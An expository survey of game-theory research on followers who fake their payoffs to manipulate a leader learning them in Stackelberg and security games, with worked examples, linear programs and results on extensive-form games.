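# Followers who fake their payoffs to manipulate a leader who is learning them

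## How a leader learns a follower's payoffs, and why the follower may lie

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment and then chooses his own action. (By convention the leader is "she" and the follower "he".) The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed that when two firms share a market, a firm that can commit to a production quantity has an advantage over its rival. The model's best-known users are now security agencies. The Los Angeles airport police, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service have used algorithms for such games to deploy their patrols, with the agency as leader and a possible attacker as follower.

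To choose a good commitment, the leader needs to know the follower's payoffs. Often she does not know them and has to infer them from his behavior. A follower who realizes this has a reason to act as if his payoffs were different, so that she chooses a commitment that suits him. Research on this manipulation dates mostly from 2019 onward and consists largely of theorems about small, exactly specified games.

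### Commitment and best responses

Suppose the leader has $m$ actions and the follower has $n$. The tables $u^L$ and $u^F$ give the leader's and follower's payoffs for each pair of actions. The leader can commit to a mixed strategy $x$, which is a probability distribution over her actions. If the follower plays action $j$, her expected payoff is $u^L(x,j)=\sum_i x_i\,u^L(i,j)$, and his is the same sum with $u^F$ in place of $u^L$. An action that gives him the highest expected payoff against $x$ is a best response to $x$. He gains nothing by randomizing, because her strategy is already fixed when he chooses.

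Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala use a small game in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* to show the value of commitment. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the leader and follower move at the same time, U is better for her whatever he does, so he plays L and she gets 2. If she can commit to D, he answers with R and she gets 3. She does better still by committing to each row with probability one half. Both columns then give him an expected payoff of 0.5, and if he chooses R, her expected payoff is 3.5. More generally, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) proved in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, where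 each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's.

The standard prediction for such a game is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, a commitment $x^*$ and a response $j^*$ with

$$(x^*, j^*) \in \arg\max_{x,\; j \in BR(x)} u^L(x,j),$$

where $BR(x)$ is the set of the follower's best responses to $x$. The maximum runs over $j$ as well as $x$, so the formula has the follower break his ties in the leader's favor. That looks generous. At the half-and-half commitment he could just as well play L, which would leave her with 1.5. But she can buy the response she wants very cheaply, by moving a sliver of probability $\varepsilon$ from U to D. R is then strictly better for him, and she gets $3.5-\varepsilon$. Without the tie rule she could come as close as she liked to 3.5 and never reach it, so no best commitment would exist.

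Von Stengel and Zamir also showed that for almost all games the leader can get arbitrarily close to her equilibrium payoff even if the follower breaks ties against her. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) shows that for almost all payoffs, if the leader's best commitment is mixed rather than pure, the follower has another best response to it that leaves the leader worse off. She should therefore stop a little short of the exact optimum. If she stops too close to it, a follower who is careless or willing to give up a little payoff can still harm her significantly.

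### Learning by trying commitments

A leader who knows both payoff tables can easily compute her best commitment. For each of the follower's $n$ actions, she solves a linear program that finds her best commitment among those that make that action a best response. She then takes the best of the $n$ solutions. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published this method in 2006.

The leader can solve her linear programs without learning the follower's payoffs as numbers. She only needs to find the boundaries between the regions of her strategies where different follower actions are best responses. These regions are convex, and their boundaries are flat. Along each boundary, the follower is indifferent between two actions. In the game above, the leader's strategy is the probability of U, and the only boundary is at one half.

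In 2009 Letchford and colleagues turned this into a learning procedure in which the leader repeatedly commits to a strategy and observes the follower's response. She first tries random commitments until she has a point in every region of reasonable size. She then tests a commitment that falls in two of her estimated regions and picks a known point that drew a different response. She repeatedly halves the line between them to find a point on a boundary. Next, she tests the corners of a tiny simplex around that point and repeats the halving between corners that draw different responses, which gives her enough points to determine the whole boundary plane. She repeats this process until the estimated regions no longer overlap.

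Random trials find small regions slowly, and later work reduced the number of trials needed. In *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014) studied security games, in which a defender spreads limited protection over targets and an attacker picks one. They searched over the probability that each target is covered, a far smaller space than all possible deployments, and needed only polynomially many trials. In *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019) reduced the number of trials for $n$ targets to roughly $n^3L$, where $L$ is the number of bits needed to write down a payoff. They also gave a method for general Stackelberg games that is efficient as long as one of the two players has few actions, and proved that in the worst case every method needs exponentially many trials. Their method relied on some awkward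 assumptions, such as ties breaking whichever way the algorithm needs. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, by Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), removed these assumptions.

All of this work assumes that the follower responds truthfully. Peng and colleagues model him as an oracle that returns his real best response to any commitment. Letchford and colleagues recognize that a follower could mislead the leader over time, and they exclude this by assuming either that a new follower arrives in every round or that the follower is myopic, meaning that he maximizes the current round's payoff and ignores the effect on later rounds. Blum and colleagues concede that learning from responses may be questionable when the attacker is a terrorist, but find it perfectly reasonable for routine operations against, say, a smuggler. The smuggler is not obviously the safer case, though, because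 someone who uses the same crossing every week can gain a good deal by distorting what the patrols learn about him.

### A lie worked through

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2021) includes a game that shows how much a follower can gain by lying. As before, the leader picks the row and her payoff comes first. The leader does not know the follower's number $a$, which is between 0 and 1.

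| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, $a$ |
| Row 2 | 0, 1 | 0, $a$ |

Let $x$ be the probability that the leader plays the first row. She gets $x$ if the follower plays column 1 and nothing if he plays column 2. He gets $1-x$ from column 1 and $a$ from column 2, so column 1 is a best response as long as $x \le 1-a$. She wants the largest $x$ that keeps column 1 a best response, so her best commitment is $x = 1-a$.

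Suppose the true value of $a$ is 0.2. If the follower responds honestly, the leader learns to commit to $x = 0.8$. She gets 0.8 and he gets 0.2. If he instead always responds as if $a$ were 0.99, the boundary seems to lie at 0.01, so she commits to $x = 0.01$ and he plays column 1. She gets 0.01, and his real payoff is $1 - 0.01 = 0.99$.

He has multiplied his payoff by about five and divided hers by eighty. Birmpas and colleagues point out that neither factor has an upper limit in this family of games. His gain grows without bound as the true $a$ approaches 0, and her loss does so as the pretended $a$ approaches 1. He should not claim exactly 1, though. Against a follower with $a = 1$, the leader gets nothing whatever she does, so every commitment is equally good for her and she might choose $x = 1$, which would leave him with 0.2. A claim slightly below 1 gives her a single best commitment,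 which is the one he wants.

Lying lowers the follower's payoff while the leader is still learning. Suppose she searches for the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1, starting at $x = 0.5$. An honest follower plays column 1 at 0.5 and 0.75, then column 2 at 0.875, and the search closes in on 0.8. The pretender has to play column 2 for six rounds, at 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, getting 0.2 each time when column 1 would have given him at least 0.5. He collects 1.2 over these rounds. The honest follower collects about 1.57, facing different commitments because he gives different answers. Lying therefore loses the pretender 0.37 in total, but it gains him 0.79 per round once the leader has settled on her commitment.

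### Imitative deception and its assumptions

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) named this behavior imitative deception in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*. In their terms, a follower type is a full set of payoffs that the follower might have. In imitative deception, a follower of one type consistently responds as another type would, both while the leader is learning and afterwards. Other forms of deception are possible, but Gan, Xu and colleagues consider this one the simplest and most natural and expect it to be the most common in practice.

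The model leaves out whatever the players gain or lose during learning. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, justify this by assuming that the algorithm learns quickly and that the learned outcome then repeats for many rounds. Learning is reduced to a single step, in which the follower reports a type and the leader commits accordingly. That seems reasonable in the game above, where the follower loses payoff on six answers. It is a stronger assumption in large games without special structure, where the lower bound of Peng and colleagues means that learning may take exponentially many rounds and a follower who pretends would lose payoff in a great many of them. In some settings the follower does submit a report, and Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, mention online platforms that set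 prices or recommendations from the profiles their users fill in.

The follower must also keep up the act, which protects him from detection. The leader observes only actions, and a follower whose $a$ really is 0.99 would respond the same way at every $x$ she has tried or might still try, so no further tests can distinguish him from the liar. To tell them apart, she would need information from outside the game, such as what column 2 is actually worth to the follower. A follower who lies inconsistently risks being caught. If he plays column 1 at $x = 0.1$, column 2 at 0.2 and column 1 again at 0.3, no payoffs could explain his behavior, because the region for column 1 would have a hole in it. In the first version of their paper, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) note that a leader might spot this kind of irregular deception. Consistent imitation creates no such inconsistency, and Chen and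 colleagues judge it almost impossible to detect in many cases.

In the two-by-two game, the follower can stop pretending once the leader has settled on her commitment, and nothing changes. At $x = 0.01$ column 1 is his true best response as well, worth 0.99 to him against 0.2, and he has to pretend again only if she goes back to testing other commitments. In other games he can gain by dropping the pretence. Gan, Xu and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. An honest follower always defects, so the leader defects too. If he pretends that mutual cooperation is worth 1 to him, a leader who has to commit to one action outright will cooperate, and he cooperates in return. Both then get −1, so the lie helps her as well, but once she has committed to cooperating he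 could defect and get 0, leaving her with −3. A leader free to randomize would exploit the same lie by defecting half the time, which puts him back at −2, so against her he should claim a value only just above 0.

In their paper on learning defenders, Gan and colleagues set this possibility aside because the switch would reveal the manipulation and complicate everything that follows. In the prisoner's dilemma, switching would gain the follower 1, once. If the leader then went back to defecting for good, the follower would lose 1 in every later round, and after two such rounds he would be worse off than if he had kept cooperating. The assumption that he won't switch therefore suits a follower who expects to face the same leader for some time and cares about those later rounds, but it poorly suits one who can take a single large gain and leave.

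Finally, most of this work assumes that the follower knows the leader's payoffs in full, while she knows only her own. He needs this knowledge to choose his lie. If the leader's single payoff of 1 had been in the second row of column 1, for example, she would commit to that row anyway, an honest follower would get 1, and lying would gain him nothing. Chen and colleagues later showed that he can learn what he needs by experiment, but if he knows her payoffs from the start, he only has to compute which payoffs are best for him to imitate. The leader is then guaranteed only her maximin value, the most she can secure whatever he does, which is 0 in the two-by-two game.

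## The best fake payoffs when any payoffs can be claimed

A follower who can claim any payoffs has infinitely many payoff tables to choose from, so he cannot find the best one by trying them all. Birmpas and colleagues instead started by asking which outcomes he can induce. An outcome is a leader strategy $x$ together with a follower action $j$, and it is inducible if some fake payoffs make it a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Once the follower knows which outcomes are inducible, he picks the one that is best under his true payoffs and then finds fake payoffs that induce it.

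### Threatening every other commitment

Suppose for the moment that the follower may answer each commitment however he likes, whether or not any payoffs could explain his answers. He wants the leader to commit to $x$, and he wants to respond with $j$. So he answers $j$ at $x$, and at every other commitment he plays whichever action is worst for her there. If she strays from $x$, the most she can get is her maximin value,

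$$M=\max_{y}\,\min_{\ell}\,u^L(y,\ell).$$

The leader will therefore play $x$ as long as $u^L(x,j)\ge M$. If the target outcome gives her less than $M$, no threat can make her accept it, because she has a strategy that secures $M$ whatever the follower does. So the follower can induce an outcome by free answers exactly when it gives the leader at least $M$.

In the game from the previous section with the unknown number $a$, $M$ is 0 and every outcome passes. The limit has more bite in this game, where the leader again picks the row and her payoff comes first:

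| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 3 | 1, 0 |

Column 1 is better for the follower in both rows. If he is honest, he always plays it, so the leader commits to row 1 and gets 2, while he gets 1. He would prefer that she play row 2, where column 1 gives him 3. Let $x$ be the probability of row 1. Column 1 gives her $2x$ and column 2 gives her $1-x$, and the smaller of the two is highest at $x=1/3$, so $M=2/3$. He can't get her to always play row 2, because column 1 would then give her 0, which is less than $M$. He can get her to play $x=1/3$, where column 1 gives her exactly 2/3 and gives him $\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac23\cdot 3=7/3$.

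### Answers that real payoffs could produce

Free answers of this kind can reveal that the follower is faking. Suppose that in the game above he aimed for $x=1/2$ with column 1, which gives the leader 1. His threats would be column 1 below 1/3 and column 2 above it, except that he would answer column 1 at exactly 1/2. The hole this leaves in the region for column 2 would reveal the faking.

Birmpas and colleagues therefore added a condition from *Learning Convex Partitions and Computing Game-theoretic Equilibria from Best Response Queries* (Goldberg and Marmolejo-Cossío, 2018). The follower's answers must divide the leader's strategies into convex regions with flat sides, as true best responses do. Two regions may overlap only at their borders, unless they are identical. A leader can test whether the follower's answers have this form.

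He can pass this test by answering $j$ wherever $j$ gives the leader no more than she gets at the target, since she has no reason to prefer those commitments. Everywhere else he plays whichever of his other actions is worst for her. In the example, he plays column 1 up to $x=1/2$ and column 2 beyond it, where she gets less than 1/2.

The smoother threats are just as powerful. If they failed, then at some commitment $y$ even the worst of the other actions would give the leader more than her payoff at the target. Action $j$ would also give her more at $y$ (or at a point just beside it), because the follower uses the other actions only where $j$ is too good for her. Every action would then give her more than the target does, so her maximin value would exceed her payoff at the target, and the target would not have been inducible.

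With two actions for the leader, answers that pass the convex-region test always fit some payoffs. With three they may not. Birmpas and colleagues show this with a game in which the leader's payoffs are

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Let $y_1,y_2,y_3$ be the probabilities of the rows. The follower wants the leader to split evenly between rows 1 and 2 while he plays column 1. This gives her 1/2, which is also her maximin value. Under the smoothed threats, he plays column 1 when $y_1\ge 1/2$. When $y_1\le 1/2$, he plays column 2 if $y_2\ge y_3$ and column 3 if $y_3\ge y_2$. All three regions are convex and fit together without gaps.

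But no payoff table produces them. The difference between the payoffs of two follower actions is a linear function of the leader's probabilities, so two actions that tie along part of a straight line tie along all of it. Here the border between columns 1 and 2 and the border between columns 1 and 3 are two halves of the same line, $y_1=1/2$. Column 1 would have to tie with both other columns along the whole line, so columns 2 and 3 would tie with each other there too. But where $y_3$ is larger than $y_2$, the follower is supposed to strictly prefer column 3 to column 2.

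A leader who has mapped all the regions could also detect this. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (Borgwardt and Frongillo, 2017) gives a linear program that decides whether a partition into flat-sided cells is a power diagram, meaning that each cell can be assigned a linear function that is the largest of them all exactly on that cell. The paper applies this to contracts that reward people for honest reports, but regions of best responses have the same form, with the follower's expected payoffs as the linear functions. The program takes the borders as given and searches for payoffs that make the actions on either side of each border equally good along it. If it finds none, the answers are fake.

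### Building payoffs that do the same work

This exact test does not protect the leader, because Birmpas and colleagues proved that any outcome the follower can induce can be induced with answers that pass it. Every outcome that gives the leader at least $M$ is an equilibrium under some payoff table, and the follower can compute such a table in polynomial time. Because his answers come from a complete table, it does not matter which learning algorithm the leader runs, or whether she observes his responses or asks for his payoffs directly.

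If no commitment gives her more from $j$ than the target does, he can simply claim that $j$ always pays him 1 and everything else 0. Otherwise he chooses a set $\hat S$ of punishing actions that does not include $j$. Let $k$ be the punishing action that is worst for the leader at the target $x$, and let $\alpha$ be a positive weight. He then claims the payoffs

$$\tilde u^F(y,\ell)=\begin{cases}-u^L(y,\ell) & \text{if } \ell\in\hat S,\\[2pt] -u^L(y,k)+\alpha\,\bigl(u^L(x,j)-u^L(y,j)\bigr) & \text{if } \ell=j,\\[2pt] -u^L(y,k)-1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

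Setting $y$ equal to each row in turn gives the entries of the table. The follower looks like the leader's enemy except when he plays $k$. His fake payoffs for the punishing actions are her payoffs with the sign reversed, and the unused actions give him less than $k$ does, so he never plays them. Action $j$ gives him more than $k$ only at commitments where it gives her less than the target would.

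The proof is short when, at every commitment, at least one action other than $j$ gives the leader no more than the target does. The follower then puts all the actions other than $j$ into $\hat S$ and sets $\alpha=1$. At the target the term with $\alpha$ is zero, so $j$ ties with $k$, his best punishing action there, and $j$ is a best response. If $j is also a best response to another commitment $y$, it pays him at least as much as $k$, so $u^L(y,j)\le u^L(x,j)$. If a punishing action is a best response to $y$, it is the worst action for the leader other than $j$, so by assumption she gets no more than at the target. No commitment therefore gives her more than the target, and the tie at $x$ breaks in her favor.

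The game with the unknown $a$ falls under this case, because column 2 always gives the leader 0. Suppose the follower wants her to commit to row 1 with probability $t$ and wants to answer with column 1. If she plays row 1 with probability $x$, the formula gives him a fake payoff of $t-x$ from column 1 and 0 from column 2. Column 1 is then a best response when $x\le t$, and column 2 is when $x\ge t$. For $t=0.01$, column 1's fake payoffs are −0.99 in row 1 and 0.01 in row 2. Adding 0.99 to every entry doesn't change his best responses, and it gives the table from the earlier lie that $a$ is 0.99.

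In the three-by-three game, the punishing actions are too weak by themselves. If the leader commits to row 1, columns 2 and 3 both give her 1, while the target gives her only 1/2. Setting $\alpha=1$ with both columns as punishments also fails, because she would then commit to row 1 with probability 3/4 and row 3 with probability 1/4. The follower's fake payoffs tie columns 1 and 3 at that commitment, and column 3 gives her 5/8, which is more than the target's 1/2, so he has to choose the weight more carefully.

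Birmpas and colleagues find the weight by looking at the commitments where $j$ gives the leader at least as much as the target does. Among these, let $y^*$ be the one where the worst of the other actions is best for her, let $V$ be what she gets from that worst action, and let $S$ be the set of actions that give her exactly $V$ at $y^*$. The argument about smoothed threats shows that $V\le u^L(x,j)$. From $y^*$, no small change of strategy can raise her payoff from $j$ without lowering her payoff from some action in $S$, since otherwise a better $y^*$ would exist. Farkas' lemma is a standard result by which either a system of linear equations has a non-negative solution or a direction exists that rules one out. Here the direction would be exactly such a change of strategy. Since there is none, the solution exists, and it supplies weights $\lambda_\ell\ge 0$ with

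$$u^L(x,j)-u^L(y,j)\;\ge\;\sum_{\ell\in S}\lambda_\ell\,\bigl(u^L(y,\ell)-V\bigr)\quad\text{for every } y.$$

The follower punishes only with actions whose weight is positive, and he sets $\alpha=1/\lambda_k$. Suppose that some punishing action $\ell$ were a best response to $y$ and gave the leader more than the target does. Every punishing action would then give her more than $V$, because $\ell$ is the worst of them for her at $y$. Every term on the right would be positive, so the left side would be at least $\lambda_k(u^L(y,k)-V)$. By the formula for the fake payoffs, his fake payoff from $j$ would then be at least $-V$. This is more than his fake payoff from $\ell$, which is $-u^L(y,\ell)$, so $\ell$ could not be a best response.

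In the three-by-three game, column 1 gives her $1-y_1$, and the average of columns 2 and 3 gives her $y_1$. Whatever she gains on column 1 she loses on that average, so the weights are one half each and $\alpha=2$. The follower claims these payoffs:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Row 3 | −3/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |

The border between columns 1 and 2 is still $y_1=1/2$, but the border between columns 1 and 3 has tilted to $y_1=2y_3$. The follower now plays column 3 at some commitments where he played column 1 under the smoothed threats. Column 3 gives the leader 1/2 all along this border, so she gains nothing from the change, and he can still induce his target.

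### The linear program

Finding the best lie is now routine. For each of his actions $j$, the follower solves

$$\max_{x}\; u^F(x,j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u^L(x,j)\ge M,$$

where $x$ ranges over the leader's mixed strategies and $u^F$ is his true payoff. He takes the best of the $n$ solutions and builds the fake payoffs for it. One more linear program gives him $M$. He has hardly more to compute than a leader who knows his payoffs and wants her best commitment.

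For the game with the number $a$, the program for column 1 maximizes $1-x$ subject to $x\ge 0$, which gives the follower 1 at $x=0$. The program for column 2 gives him $a$ for every $x$. So the best outcome he can induce is the second row with column 1, where the leader gets nothing.

His best lie doesn't always reduce her payoff to $M$. In the game of Letchford and colleagues with rows U and D, an honest follower gets 0.5 and the leader gets 3.5. Her maximin value is 2, which she secures by playing U. In the program for column L, his only choice is the commitment to U, which gives him 1 and her 2. In the program for column R, he chooses the commitment to D, which also gives him 1 but gives her 3. Compared with honesty, the first lie lowers her payoff by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, though he gains the same from both.

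### When the fake game has several equilibria

When the follower induces an outcome, it becomes one of the leader's best commitments, but she may have others that are equally good. She moves first and has no reason to choose the one he prefers. The follower in the game with the number $a$ should therefore claim slightly less than 1. This moves the threshold from 0 to a small positive $t$, and he loses only $t$. Birmpas and colleagues had him claim exactly 1 in 2020 but changed this to a number below 1 in the journal version.

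In most games he can make the equilibrium unique with a similarly small loss. Birmpas and colleagues proved that if the leader has a single best row against each column, then for any $\varepsilon>0$ the follower can find fake payoffs with a unique equilibrium that gives him within $\varepsilon$ of the best inducible payoff. The condition holds with probability 1 if her payoffs are drawn at random. The method gives her a little more than she needs to accept the outcome, so that every alternative is strictly worse for her. He first solves a linear program to find the most extra payoff he can give her while losing at most $\varepsilon$ himself. He then builds fake payoffs much like the ones above, with a large $\alpha$ and a small adjustment that breaks any remaining ties.

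He sometimes cannot avoid this small loss. In one of their examples the payoffs are

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1/4 | 0, 1/3 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1/4 | 1, 1/2 |
| Row 3 | 1/2, 1 | 1/4, 1/6 |

The follower wants the leader to play row 3 while he plays column 1, which gives him 1 and gives her 1/2, exactly her maximin value. But she can also split evenly between rows 1 and 2. If he answers that split with column 1, she again gets 1/2, so the equilibrium is not unique. If he answers it only with column 2, he must also play column 2 when she shifts slightly toward row 2, which gives her more than 1/2, so she prefers that to row 3. He therefore aims for her to play row 3 with probability 0.99 and row 1 with probability 0.01. She then gets 0.505 and he gets 0.9925, and suitable fake payoffs make this her only best commitment.

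Where the leader has tied best rows, uniqueness can cost him everything:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/4, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1/2 | 1/3, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1/4, 1 | 2/3, 0 |

The follower gets a positive payoff only from column 1, which never gives the leader more than 1/4, while column 2 always gives her at least 1/3. If his claimed payoffs make column 2 a best response to even one commitment, she will make such a commitment and he will get 0. So he must claim that column 1 is always strictly better, but then rows 1 and 3 are equally good for her and the equilibrium is not unique. The best outcome he can induce gives him 1, but the best he can induce as a unique equilibrium gives him 0.

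That comparison makes his position look worse than it is. If he claims that column 1 is always better, he gets 1/2 if she picks row 1, 1 if she picks row 3, and something in between if she mixes them. A sensible follower would accept that uncertainty, since getting at least 1/2 is better than a certain 0.

### What the leader loses

Against an honest follower, the leader gets at least her Nash payoff. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, extended this comparison to correlated equilibria, in which a mediator recommends actions to the players. Her maximin value lies at the other end. It is a lower bound on her Nash payoff, as Chen and colleagues point out in their paper on learning to manipulate, and it is all that she can count on if he may claim any payoffs. The games above show how differently this can turn out for her:

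| Game | Honest follower | Simultaneous moves | After his best lie | Maximin value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown number, $a=0.2$ | 0.8 | 0 | just above 0 | 0 |
| Rows U and D | 3.5 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| Column 1 better for him in both rows | 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

With the unknown number, the follower's lying removes the leader's advantage from moving first but does no further damage. In the game with rows U and D, she may keep part of the advantage. The last row is the most troubling. With simultaneous moves, the follower would play column 1, which is better for him in both rows, and the leader would respond with row 1 and get 2. When she instead learns his payoffs and commits to a strategy based on them, she gets only 2/3, which she could have secured without learning anything.

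This result depends heavily on the follower's freedom to claim any payoffs. If the leader in this last game knew only that column 1 gives the follower more than column 2 in both rows, his lie would fail. Any payoffs he could still claim would make column 1 his best response whatever she commits to, so she would commit to row 1 and get 2. Birmpas and colleagues leave open whether he can still compute his best lie efficiently when his claimed payoffs must stay close to his true ones. Researchers have studied such limits more closely in security games, where the best fake payoffs make the game look zero-sum.

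### Games played over a tree

In many situations, the players take turns and each sees what the other has done so far. Chen, Deng and Li (2022) extended the analysis to these games in *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games*. Each game is a tree in which one of the two players moves at each branching point and each leaf has a payoff for both. The leader commits in advance to what she will do at all of her branching points, and the follower can claim any payoffs he likes for the leaves. The earlier linear programs are impractical here because converting the tree into an ordinary table would make it exponentially larger.

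If the leader must commit to definite moves, the maximin rule still applies. Her maximin value is found by working up the tree from the leaves, taking the highest value where she moves and the lowest where the follower moves. A leaf is inducible exactly when it gives her at least this value. To reach a leaf when he moves first, the follower can claim that it is his favorite, that his interests are opposed to hers throughout the branch that is worst for her, and that he dislikes all the other leaves. If the leaf lies inside that worst branch, he constructs the false payoffs within the branch and claims to dislike everything outside it. He can find his best inducible leaf and the payoffs to claim for it in time proportional to the size of the tree.

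Once the leader can randomize, the follower cannot always induce an outcome that gives her more than her maximin value for the whole game. Suppose she moves first. If she goes right, the game ends and she gets 2. If she goes left, the follower chooses between a leaf that gives her 4 and one that gives her 8, so her maximin value is 4. If she went left half the time and he then chose the leaf worth 8, she would get 5 on average. He can't induce this, because he chooses after she has gone left, and his choice does not depend on how likely she was to do so. She would therefore go left every time and get 8. In a table game, he could punish her for choosing the wrong probabilities.

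He regains this power if he moves before the leader. Suppose the game starts with a move in which he may quit, which ends the game and gives her 4. He claims payoffs of −5 for quitting, −8 and −2 at the leaves worth 8 and 2 to her, and −18 at the leaf worth 4. If she goes left with probability $p$, his claimed payoff from playing on is $-2-6p$, which is at least −5 only if $p\le 1/2$. She gets $2+6p$ if he plays on and 4 if he quits, so her best commitment is $p=1/2$.

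Chen and colleagues turned these observations into a test that works down the tree. Where the leader moves, all the branches she uses must give her the same payoff, that payoff must be at least her maximin value at that point, and the outcome in each of these branches must be inducible within the branch. Where the follower moves, it is enough that either the outcome is inducible within the branch he takes, or some branch he passes up has a maximin value for her no higher than what she gets, so that he can threaten to take it.

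The inducible outcomes do not form a convex set, so the follower cannot find his best one with a single linear program. However, at least one of his best inducible outcomes puts positive probability on no more than two leaves, so the leader randomizes at no more than one point. The follower can therefore find such an outcome in polynomial time by checking pairs of leaves. Randomizing helps a leader who faces an honest follower, and in one example from Chen and colleagues it raises her payoff from 2 to 2.8. But they also proved that the follower's best lie is worth at least as much to him when she can randomize as when she cannot.

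The game may have several equilibria under the claimed payoffs. An optimistic follower assumes the leader will choose the one he wants, while a pessimistic follower claims only payoffs that lead to a single outcome. For the pessimist, the inequalities in the test become strict, and sometimes nothing satisfies them. For example, if all leaves are worth the same to the leader, no claim can single one out. In other games, the pessimist can get as close as he likes to the optimist's payoff without reaching it, or he gets far less.

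The pessimist can get arbitrarily close to the optimist's best payoff whenever one of the optimist's best outcomes mixes two leaves that the leader values differently. He shifts a little probability toward the leaf she prefers, which makes his outcome strictly better for her than the alternatives. Chen and colleagues fully describe the games in which the gap between the two followers' payoffs closes. They also give a polynomial-time method for checking whether the pessimist has a best lie. If he does, the method finds it, and if not, it finds a lie whose payoff is as close to the best as he likes.

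Suppose the leader can also misstate her own payoffs, so that both players announce payoffs and the announcements determine the outcome. If she announces the truth and the follower announces his best lie, neither can gain by announcing something else, so lying doesn't protect her from a follower who is already lying optimally.

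## Attackers in security games: the zero-sum disguise and its limits

The patrol agencies mentioned at the start play security games, in which the defender is the leader and the attacker is the follower. More protection at any target is better for the defender and worse for the attacker. Because of this, the attacker usually does best by pretending that his interests are exactly opposed to the defender's. She then learns a strategy that she could have computed without knowing anything about him.

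### Coverage and payoffs

A defender with $m$ guards and $n$ targets, where $m<n$, can assign the guards in a huge number of ways. Both players care only about the probability $c_i$ that a guard protects target $i$. The list of these probabilities is her coverage, and by randomizing over assignments she can achieve any coverage that adds up to at most $m$. If the attacker attacks target $i$, the expected payoffs are

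$$u^L(c,i)=c_i\,r^L_i+(1-c_i)\,p^L_i,\qquad u^F(c,i)=(1-c_i)\,r^F_i+c_i\,p^F_i.$$

When the attacker strikes target $i$, the defender gets the reward $r^L_i$ if the target is guarded and the penalty $p^L_i$ if not. The attacker gets the reward $r^F_i$ if the target is unguarded and the penalty $p^F_i$ if a guard stops him. For both players, the reward at each target is higher than the penalty. The attacker's fake payoffs must also satisfy this condition, so he can exaggerate or play down the value of a target, but he can't claim to prefer being caught.

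A defender who believes she knows the attacker's payoffs first protects the target he likes best. Once that target is no more attractive to him than his second choice, she protects both, and so on until she runs out of guards or has fully protected one of these targets. At the end, several targets tie as his best response and the rest have no protection. He attacks whichever of the tied targets is best for her.

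### One guard and two targets

In their paper on learning defenders, Gan and colleagues give an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack succeeds at either target and nothing if the guard stops it. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing if the guard stops him.

If the attacker is honest, the defender covers A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. Both targets are then worth 3/4 to him. He attacks A, and she gets −1/4. If she protected A more, his best target would be B, which she protects less.

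Suppose he instead responds as if A were also worth only 1 to him. She then splits the guard evenly between the targets. Under his fake payoffs they tie, so he can attack A without revealing the deception. His true payoff is $\tfrac12\cdot 3=3/2$, twice what he gets by responding honestly, and her loss doubles to 1/2.

Other claims about the value of A work less well:

| Claimed value of A | Coverage of A and B | He attacks | His true payoff | Her payoff |
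|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the truth) | 3/4, 1/4 | A | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | A | 1 | −1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | A | 3/2 | −1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 | B | 1/3 | −1/3 |

If he claims a value $v$ of at least 1, she covers A with probability $v/(v+1)$ and he gets $3/(v+1)$, so he wants $v$ as low as possible. But if he claims less than 1, she protects B more than A and wants him to attack B, and since ties break in her favor, he has to attack B. At exactly 1 she doesn't care which target he attacks, so he can claim slightly more than 1 to make sure the tie breaks toward A.

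If the attacker claims a value of 1, his fake payoffs are the leader's payoffs with the sign reversed, so he is in effect telling her that the game is zero-sum.

### Why the best lie leads to the maximin strategy

Gan and colleagues proved a similar result for every security game. Whatever the attacker's true payoffs are, one of his best lies leads the defender to play a maximin strategy, a coverage that maximizes her worst-case payoff. Nguyen and Xu proved the same result in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* (2019).

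As in any Stackelberg game, no lie can push her below that value, $M$. If the attacker is to attack target $i$, she must therefore get at least $M$ there, which requires a coverage of at least

$$c_i\;\ge\;\max\left\{0,\;\frac{M-p^L_i}{r^L_i-p^L_i}\right\}.$$

The defender has a maximin strategy that gives every target exactly this minimum. No lie can leave any target with less protection than this strategy does, so the attacker's best option is to make her play it and then attack the target he truly likes best. In a general game, the best commitment to induce may depend on which action the follower plans to take.

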